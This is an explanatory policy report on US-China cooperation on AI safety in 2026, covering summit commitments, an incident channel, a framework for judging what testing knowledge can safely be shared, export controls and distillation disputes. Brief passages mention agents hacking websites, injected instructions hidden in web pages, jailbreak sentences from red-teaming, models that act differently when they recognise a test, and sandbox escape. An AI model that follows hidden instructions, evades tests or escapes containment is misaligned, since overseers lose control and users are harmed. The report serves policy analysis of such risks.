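# Where the United States and China could cooperate on AI safety: testing, standards, biosecurity and agent permissions

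## What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China are racing to build advanced AI, but governments, researchers and companies in both countries are also trying to reduce its dangers together. The case for cooperation is that the risks cross borders. Someone could use a model from either country to attack a power grid or get help with a biological weapon, and an AI system that escapes its operator's control can do damage on computers anywhere. Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. The US company OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous systems had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

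The two governments held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Nothing formal followed until 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Those meetings led to two written commitments, to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Much of what officials have since described as agreed or expected comes from speeches and interviews.

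### The basic terms

A trained AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called **model weights**, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by retraining it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer cannot recall it after release, so safeguards that users can remove then offer little protection.

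An **AI agent** is a system that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or using websites. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may send an email or delete a file before anyone catches the mistake.

A **safety evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, that could cause harm. For example, an evaluator might ask several models the same questions about handling viruses and have virologists grade the answers. **Red-teaming** is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, for example by hiding an instruction in a web page that an agent will read. A finding of no harmful behavior depends heavily on the attackers' skill, so such findings are hard to compare between teams and even harder to compare between countries.

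Cooperation includes coordination and collaboration. In **coordination**, each side pursues an agreed goal separately. For example, both governments might decide that developers should test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and each government would then oversee its own companies. **Collaboration** is joint work, such as American and Chinese scientists writing a test together and running it side by side. Coordination requires less trust and reveals less to the other side. The two governments have promised in writing to exchange views, which is less demanding than either.

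### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The Geneva talks took place under Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden. They led to the November 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports that Biden and Xi agreed then that humans must make any decision to use such weapons.

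That commitment is narrow, because a head of state can honour it and still let AI sort the radar data, rank the threats and draft the options he is given. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would rather extend the 2024 agreement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and have the United States and China work out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risk.

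Formal contact on AI risk stopped after 2024. Before the leaders took up the issue, some prominent Chinese figures called for contact to resume. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for reviving the government-to-government talks at Davos in January 2026. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, spoke in Munich the following month and urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

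Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue, but it did not specify the scope. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks on "AI protocols" would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and counted them among the visit's three most important achievements. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. So the Americans seemed mainly interested in who might get hold of a model, while the Chinese left room to discuss the safety of the models themselves.

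Chinese scholars who wrote around the time of the visit do not speak for their government, but their proposals give some idea of what Beijing could accept. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow subjects where both sides clearly share the risk. Her examples were technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises, dialogue on terminology and communication about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supported exchanging evaluation methods and red-teaming practices, but only if the exchange was reciprocal. She wrote that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that Washington alone had defined. She also warned against using AI security as a pretext for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. An American proposal for a test that only one side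 had designed would fail her condition, however good the test was.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, as aisafetychina reported at the time. They started after about eighteen.

### The September agreement

On Sunday 20 September, the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for the eighth round of trade consultations. The Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) ends with a single sentence on AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry gave the exchange more weight when a spokesman called it the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism. The ministry named He and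 Bessent as the leads, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, so AI safety had come under the officials who negotiate tariffs. The ministry did not describe what the two had discussed.

Xi's state visit to Washington took up the second half of the same week, and by Saturday 26 September each government had published its own account of the results. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's version, quoted by The Straits Times, the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a China-US AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The two sides agreed to meet for it again in November. *Urgent* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two points and calls the November meeting the "next round", which makes sense if New York was the previous one.

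The White House gave the American account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Straits Times reported that the fact sheet described the outcomes in similar terms, except that "SI", for "super intelligence", replaced "AI". The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that both leaders had agreed to the "SI" wording, a claim that also appears in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two accounts also differ slightly on timing: the White House said the dialogue would meet "by November", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while the Chinese wording is "in November".

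The difference in names probably does little harm, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a synonym for AI in general. But researchers usually use the word for a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, so an outsider who read only the American title could conclude that the talks concern hypothetical future machines. The Chinese title alone could suggest that they cover every chatbot. The White House also announced agreement on the American term, but Chinese officials and state media still did not use it.

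Both accounts describe a place to talk, and the published commitment is to exchange views, which does not bind either side to a test, a standard or a limit on any model. Neither account defines the incident channel. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions were what counts as an incident and who sits at each end. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts saw value in the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Two days after the announcement, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

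### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the US expected the two countries to share best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping people in command of the technology. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covered the remarks.

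The September wording, as the Chinese ministry gave it, does not mention pre-release testing. One official said before the two sides met that he expected the talks to include it. That is plausible, since Xiao and Cai had both proposed exchanges on evaluation in May, which shows support on the Chinese side, at least among scholars. Discussing testing would also go beyond Bessent's aim that month of keeping models away from terrorists, because each government would have to discuss how its own companies test their products. Two weeks after the speech, the commentator Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

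Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report contains no reply from Trump on AI, and his quoted remarks concern the relationship in general and Taiwan.

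A day later, back in Washington, Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His words, as Reuters reported them in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, leave the understanding's scope somewhat unclear. He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first statement would apply even to a drone picking a target, while an army could satisfy the second with one signature at the start of a campaign.

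No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz pointed out, and the American side has not explained whether a commander would have to approve an operation as a whole or each strike within it. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The reported understanding covers far more decisions than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It may well reflect what the two men said to each other, but until Beijing confirms it or someone publishes a text, an official planning further work should treat it as Bessent's report of a conversation.

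Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that if nobody defines which decisions must remain with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations, and a human would be "involved" only in form.

### What each leader wants

Xi has consistently called for human control of AI, a position that fits the nuclear agreement, the Shenzhen remarks and, if Bessent's report is accurate, the military understanding. This commits him to little, since hardly anyone argues for AI outside human control and he has not publicly set a test for it. China's reaction to American policy shows more clearly what it resists. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

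Trump opposes international AI rules. VOA quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. In September, when he agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Yet at the APEC summit he said of superintelligence that "we have to watch it. We have to be careful." He called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". He urged caution in these comments but named no rule he would accept, though some read them as openness to moderate rules. His remarks are compatible with an exchange of testing practices, which restricts nobody, but hard to reconcile with a treaty.

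Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested to AFP that Trump feels able to hold the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chan thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Bessent's interview supports Chan's reading. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he saw no conflict between keeping that lead and the military understanding.

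### The November session and the G20

The two governments had promised another round of the dialogue for November. The only specific date to emerge was 27 November, which the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. UDN said both sides had confirmed the date and were preparing the session within the trade consultation mechanism, with the agenda and participants still under discussion.

News coverage up to 4 December appears to contain no report that the session took place. A week without reports is weak evidence that it didn't, because the officials may have met without publicity. They may also have postponed it. UDN itself described the September commitment as a round within the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December. One or both governments may also count the presidents' exchange in Shenzhen as the November round, since Bessent had said beforehand that the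 meeting would advance the dialogue.

Other US-China talks that month are better documented. An agriculture working group that grew out of the same New York consultations met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the commerce ministry announced the meeting on the 25th, according to World Journal's *川普喊做更多事 川習三會後 美中貿委會農業工作組首開會*. Defence officials met in Washington for two days early in the month to discuss crisis communications, and a maritime safety group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The commerce ministry had also publicised the New York exchange on AI within days, so its silence this time makes a delay somewhat more likely than an unannounced success.

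Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting of the year. It is unclear whether they will discuss the AI dialogue there. They also have urgent trade issues to discuss, because the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027 and Washington complains that China has not eased supplies of rare earths as it promised, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

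## Deciding what can be shared safely

The September agreement commits the two governments to exchange views on AI risks but doesn't specify what they will share. Anyone preparing a proposal has to judge whether it would reveal too much, and the subject alone isn't enough to tell. "Sharing safety tests" could mean sending a two-page note on how a laboratory scores a model's answers, or giving a foreign team several weeks with an unreleased model.

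*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical way to tell such proposals apart. The researchers note that the usual checks on international research mostly concern the partner and the general subject, for instance whether the partner's institution has military links, and few consider how a particular technology works. They therefore list four risks that matter especially in joint work on AI safety.

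### The four risks

Joint safety work can make AI more powerful. **Capability spillover** is a gain in a model's general usefulness or power that results from safety work. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the highly rated ones. Developers use RLHF to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes models better at following instructions. If American and Chinese researchers published an improved version, any developer could use it to build a stronger model, including developers who don't care about safety.

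A project can also help the rival more than it helps one's own side. Evaluators often look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model, because a test that underestimates a dangerous ability is worse than no test. Some of these techniques are also useful outside testing. Telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their models. If an American laboratory had kept this technique secret and then revealed it during a joint test, its Chinese partner would have learned how to improve its own models.

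Cooperation could also expose sensitive information about things other than AI. For example, a serious estimate of how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to a national power grid requires detailed knowledge of the grid, including its weak points, and few governments would share that with a rival.

Finally, cooperation can give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. A partner who helps write shared software could insert a backdoor, which is a hidden way to get in later or make the software report false results. A partner with access to shared computers could use them for work outside the agreed research. These harms require bad faith, but sensitive information can leak even when both partners are honest, because people can't unlearn what a colleague has explained to them.

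### How four research areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against these risks, with ratings ranging from "minimal" to "moderate". Protocols received the lowest ratings, with "minimal" for all four risks. A protocol here is a written procedure or set of good practices, such as the steps a company should take before it releases a model. Writing one mostly involves recording what both sides already know, so neither has to teach the other a new technique. The researchers warn that governments and companies have used standard-setting to promote their own interests, but consider misuse by Chinese participants the exception.

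Research on **verification mechanisms** came next. These are technical procedures for confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The researchers rated both capability risks as minimal, because checking a known claim seldom reveals a new way to improve a model. They rated the other two risks minimal to moderate, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data center also sees its security arrangements, and a partner who helps build the inspection tool could rig it to fake compliance later. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

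Evaluations were rated slightly riskier, with "moderate" risk for sensitive information and "minimal to moderate" for the other categories. Testing whether a model can assist with a cyberattack or a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge, some of which is dangerous. Shared infrastructure, meaning software and computers used jointly for safety research, was rated "moderate" for both sensitive information and opportunities for harm. Computers that can run a large safety experiment can also help build a harmful system.

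Protocols and verification are the safest areas for cooperation because the partners can restrict them to things both already know. The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, set similar limits. Its members let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution was fixed by the treaty, so each country knew beforehand how much the others could see. An evaluation is harder to restrict because its purpose is to find out something new about what a model can do.

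These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the gaps between them are small. The researchers did not weigh the benefits of working in each area, and they say their ranking is no reason to avoid evaluations. Risk can vary more within an area than between areas. For example, testing together whether a model spreads false claims is far safer than testing together whether it can break into a bank. Verification has the further drawback that inspectors would have little to verify at present, because neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on its models in the new dialogue. Research on verification could still be worthwhile, because many of the methods are immature and a later agreement might need them.

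### Technical and non-technical engagement

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organization, makes a simpler distinction, between technical and non-technical engagement. It favors the non-technical kind, which covers subjects such as risk management, incident reporting and the "red lines" at which a dangerous ability should cause alarm. Technical engagement deals with methods that work on the models themselves, and RAND considers it riskier because many of those methods can also help build more capable or efficient models. For example, a developer could train a model to pass a test of hacking ability. Research into the inner workings of models, done largely to check that systems are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency matters a great deal to Chinese developers because they have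 trouble buying advanced chips.

The two approaches agree on protocols, so protocols are the safest place to start. They disagree on verification, which is technical but which Bucknall and colleagues rate as low-risk. Their finer test seems better here, because a rule against technical subjects would exclude a harmless method for confirming a public claim. But RAND's rule is easier to apply in a meeting, because an official who is not an engineer can tell when a conversation has moved from reporting procedures to training methods, and can stop it.

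The January 2025 RAND commentary also argues that the United States could learn from non-technical exchanges. At the time, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a scheme might work.

Sharing safety techniques could also create risks even if no secret leaks. RAND compares these techniques to "seatbelts and brakes", which could let Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously". A company or an army is more willing to put AI into an important system once it trusts the AI. The result could be a stronger competitor, or a military system that is somewhat safer but still unreliable enough to start a crisis. RAND accepts that non-technical advice can have the same effect.

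How much this matters depends on whether safety or reliability problems are keeping the rival from deploying AI. Better controls make an AI agent less dangerous if a Chinese company is going to release it anyway. But if a commander has kept AI out of a weapon because it makes too many mistakes, helping to fix them could lead the commander to use it. Commercial AI looks more like the first case, since companies in both countries already compete to release new models. It therefore makes sense to share safety rules for civilian products more freely than methods for making military systems reliable.

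### What the Cold War precedents support

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links (PALs), devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States was ahead in this technology, and sharing it with its main enemy made Americans safer because a rogue Soviet launch could have killed them. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

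The United States did not treat every nuclear power this way. RAND reports that American policymakers were afraid to share the technology with Pakistan, because tighter control over launches might encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts had helped their countries cooperate, and RAND says the lack of such contact impeded cooperation with both China and Pakistan. It concludes that modest meetings on AI could be worth holding now, even if they produce little, because they might make cooperation possible in an emergency.

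The analogy with AI is only partial. A lock on a warhead is separate from the explosive, so an engineer can describe the lock without revealing how the bomb works. Some AI safety measures are similarly separate from the model, including rules about which files an agent may open and procedures for shutting it down. Others, such as RLHF, are part of the training that makes the model useful. The PAL case is therefore a good argument for sharing controls that sit outside the model, but a much weaker one for sharing training methods.

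The **Joint Verification Experiment** went further, because scientists from the two countries did technical work together. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to test whether their instruments could determine the size of a blast. Bucknall and colleagues credit this kind of work with helping to advance arms control agreements. It shows that rivals can let each other's experts into very sensitive places if they agree beforehand on what the visitors may measure. But the two governments had already signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions and needed a way to check compliance, while American and Chinese AI scientists have no comparable treaty to work on.

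### A procedure for judging a proposal

The four risks and the precedents suggest the following way to judge any joint activity:

1. **Write down exactly what would change hands.** This might be a document, a set of questions, a list of scores, access to a model or a visit by an engineer. If the proposal includes several of these, judge each separately, because a harmless document can travel with a dangerous appendix.
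2. **Ask the four questions about each item.** Would it make AI more dangerous everywhere? Would it help the other side more? Would it reveal something sensitive about another subject? Would it give someone an opening to do harm? A single high rating is enough to stop the item, however well it does on the other three.
3. **Compare the result with doing nothing.** If the other side already has the information or could easily find it, refusing to share protects very little. The proposer should also be able to say what his own country would gain.
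4. **Remove whatever causes the high rating.** The partners can often describe the result they want without describing how to achieve it, or practice on a less sensitive subject first.
5. **Check the law, then agree on what would count as failure.** The partners should know in advance what would make them stop.

Officials who have just negotiated an exchange can easily neglect the last step, because they do not like planning for the exchange's collapse. Some warning signs are fairly clear. One side may keep receiving detailed material while sending back only generalities. A model's score may jump on the shared questions but not on new questions about the same subject, which would suggest that its developer had trained it on the test. A tester with permission to use a model may start sending far more questions than the test requires.

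The table applies the four questions to five things the two countries might exchange. The ratings are the author's own. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate these items, and the author added the "high" rating to the scale they used.

| What would be shared | More dangerous AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Opening for harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
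| Risk terms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Share now |
| Test methods | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Minimal for general tests, moderate for hacking tests | Minimal | Share design and scoring, but not tricks for raising performance |
| Adversarial test findings | Minimal | Moderate | Moderate | High until the developer fixes the flaw | Share the type of flaw after the fix |
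| Biological test content | Moderate | Moderate | High | High | Do not share |
| Agent permission rules | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal for general rules, moderate for a real system's settings | Minimal | Share the general rules |

Agreed definitions of risk terms such as "loss of control" are the safest to share, for the same reason that protocols were. The main danger is that one side writes a definition to suit itself. Test methods are also mostly safe to share, provided the evaluators leave out techniques that would improve a model's performance outside the test.

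Detailed findings from adversarial testing, or red-teaming, can be used to carry out attacks. If an American team discovers a sentence that makes a Chinese model drop its safeguards, anyone who learns that sentence can use it until the developer fixes the problem. For an open-weight model, the fix does not reach copies that people have already downloaded, so the best time to tell the developer is before release. The finding may never become safe to publish in full.

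Biological test content is unsafe to share because the questions and model answers can teach someone how to cause harm. Evaluators can still compare some results without exchanging the questions. Like PALs, permission rules for agents control the system from outside. These rules are rated slightly higher than risk terms for how much sharing them could help the rival, because good rules might lead its companies to use agents more widely. An exact list of the permissions in a working system would also help an intruder, so the partners should exchange principles and invented examples instead.

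### Legal limits on what researchers may pass on

A proposal that passes the test may still be illegal. Bucknall and colleagues write that American academics may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, which names goods and technologies subject to export controls, such as encryption software. American companies that form joint ventures also face rules on foreign investment.

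Under American export regulations, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, so a conversation at a conference in California may require a license. The regulations generally do not cover information that is already public, which gives researchers a strong reason to publish a test method before discussing it with Chinese colleagues.

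China restricts its own researchers as well. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets extends to science and technology. Under the 2021 Data Security Law and later rules, an organization may need a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without a license, and in 2020 it added some AI technologies to the catalogue, including personalized content recommendation.

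These categories do not match, which could cause trouble for an exchange meant to be reciprocal. An American institute might be free to send test results while its Chinese partner waits months for permission to send the equivalent, and the Americans could easily mistake the delay for bad faith. Partners can avoid some of this by asking lawyers in both countries about every item before they promise anything, and by starting with published material. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly proposed "selective sharing" that could begin with discussions of publicly known incidents.

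### The distillation dispute

Many Americans doubt that their country should share anything, because they believe Chinese companies are already taking what they want through **distillation**, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and uses the answers to train a weaker model, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

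On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had used large networks of fraudulent accounts since at least late 2024 and tried to extract the hidden reasoning that models produce before they answer. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Rozen and Vicens (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*, that the statement also claimed distillation improves China's "military and cyberattack capabilities".

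China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as "a common practice" that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance and, in the same reply, called for more cooperation between the two countries.

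Part of this disagreement is about what counts as wrongdoing. The American agencies accept that distillation is legitimate when the model's owner allows it, as Benin Web TV (2026) noted, but they object to companies evading access restrictions and breaking terms of use. So the ministry does not answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts by saying that everyone distills. But no court has ruled on the charges, and some of the published numbers come from American companies that compete with the accused laboratories. Anthropic, for example, said in February that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the legal and security site Lawfare.

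The accusation matters for safety cooperation because testers also send a model questions and keep the answers. An American official could reasonably ask why the government should invite Chinese evaluators to do openly what it accuses Chinese companies of doing in secret. Part of the answer is scale, since a test of 5,000 questions would produce about one three-thousandth as many exchanges as Anthropic reported. That isn't completely reassuring, because Google described a campaign of only 100,000 queries as an attack, and answers about dangerous subjects may be worth more than ordinary ones. Testers can work under limits on how many questions they ask and what they keep.

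Most of the proposals in the table avoid the problem. A definition of "loss of control" or a rule about agent permissions contains no model outputs, so nobody can use it to distill a model. If the accusation is true, the companies used fraudulent accounts and needed no official exchange, so refusing to discuss definitions or rules would not have stopped them.

The dispute has not stopped the governments from talking. The White House made a similar accusation in a memo in April, a few weeks before Trump went to Beijing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the memo as a possible complication for the visit, but the visit went ahead, as did the talks in September. However, giving a rival's engineers access to a model would require much more trust than holding talks.

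### Chip controls

The United States is also trying to slow China's AI development directly. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing chip controls by renting American chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

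The direct effect on safety work depends on the project. The new rule or the older controls could restrict a large research cluster shared by American and Chinese institutions. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers software and technology associated with the chips. Exchanging definitions or test designs requires no advanced chips, and evaluators can run many tests with far fewer than 750. The chip controls strengthen the case for starting with documents and leaving shared infrastructure until much later.

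The political effect is harder to judge. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule. Yet the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting a few days later promised greater cooperation on AI. Beijing evidently did not want to give up the talks over this rule, but it might decide differently about the next one, and suspending a dialogue would be an easy way to retaliate.

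Washington sees no contradiction. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. This could help, because he is unlikely to promise the Chinese anything the chip rules forbid, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that his safety proposals serve the same purpose as his export controls. An offer that would slow only Chinese companies would confirm that suspicion, so American negotiators should be ready to apply any procedure they propose to their own companies.

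### How far cooperation can go

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. At a panel discussion covered by VOA, he said the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither country has much wish to accept limits. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

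The Shenzhen meeting partly tests McGuire's view. In an interview, Bessent described an unwritten understanding on military decisions from the meeting that goes beyond anything in the September texts. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). So far McGuire looks roughly right about formal commitments, but his argument is weaker against small exchanges that limit neither side's technology.

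A narrowing gap between American and Chinese models could make the leader more or less cautious about sharing. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores in the autumn of 2026, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year. If that is accurate, Chinese researchers can probably work out many American methods for themselves, and secrecy delays them less than it used to. RAND anticipated this argument and replied that a lead of even a few months could be valuable if progress became much faster. Both arguments are reasonable for techniques that improve models, but neither gives much reason to withhold a shared vocabulary or a reporting form.

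George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, said that substance would follow only after the two sides had built mutual trust, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. But Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said an incident alert system requires only that both sides acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. The PAL case supports Sun's view, since Washington hardly trusted Moscow in the early 1960s. Chen's view fits better where one side would have to take the other's word, for example about results from a test that nobody else can repeat.

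James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thought that standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic for AI than arms control. Asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework, he said "the short answer is no," because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations require.

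Lewis's objection rules out a treaty that caps what each country may build, at least for now. It applies much less to exchanges that pass the four-risk test, which might even produce some of the missing data. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding restraints on either side. His examples included testing models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and building sandboxes that those models can't escape. Developers in both countries need to solve these problems for their own protection. But an attacker, or a model, would also learn from the details of a sandbox what it has to get past, so the partners would have to apply the four-risk test again to each detail they planned to discuss.

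## Finding counterparts with both expertise and authority

Once an official has decided that a test method is safe to share, the ideal counterpart is someone who understands the method, knows whether her own country's laboratories could use it, and has the power to commit her government to trying it. In both Washington and Beijing, the ability to test advanced models and the authority to regulate them or negotiate about them usually belong to different people. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, calls this the **expertise-authority gap**.

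At the Geneva talks of May 2024, a National Security Council director and a State Department envoy led the American side, and China's foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania. Asia Society thinks the channel ended after the change of president mainly because generalists had staffed it. That seems too strong. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety testing within hours of taking office, according to the news site Domino Theory, so he might well have dropped a channel staffed by engineers too. But engineers could have left a shared test for their successors to use.

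### Who does what in Washington

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the US government's largest pool of people who test advanced models. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but earlier studies call it CAISI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release.

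In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of a November AP report. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In June administration officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. Its staff still develop tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISI's partner Scale AI has used to test about 30 models.

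The Treasury leads the talks with China but has little history in AI. Bessent's staff is small, but he has more say over testing than this suggests. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made the Treasury one of three departments responsible for designing a voluntary testing system, along with Homeland Security and the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA). Commerce, where CAISI's testers work, has only a right to be consulted.

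That could make it awkward for Bessent to borrow those testers. He and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, disagreed for months over chip exports. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) called November's chip rule a policy defeat for Lutnick. Bessent has since played down their differences, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

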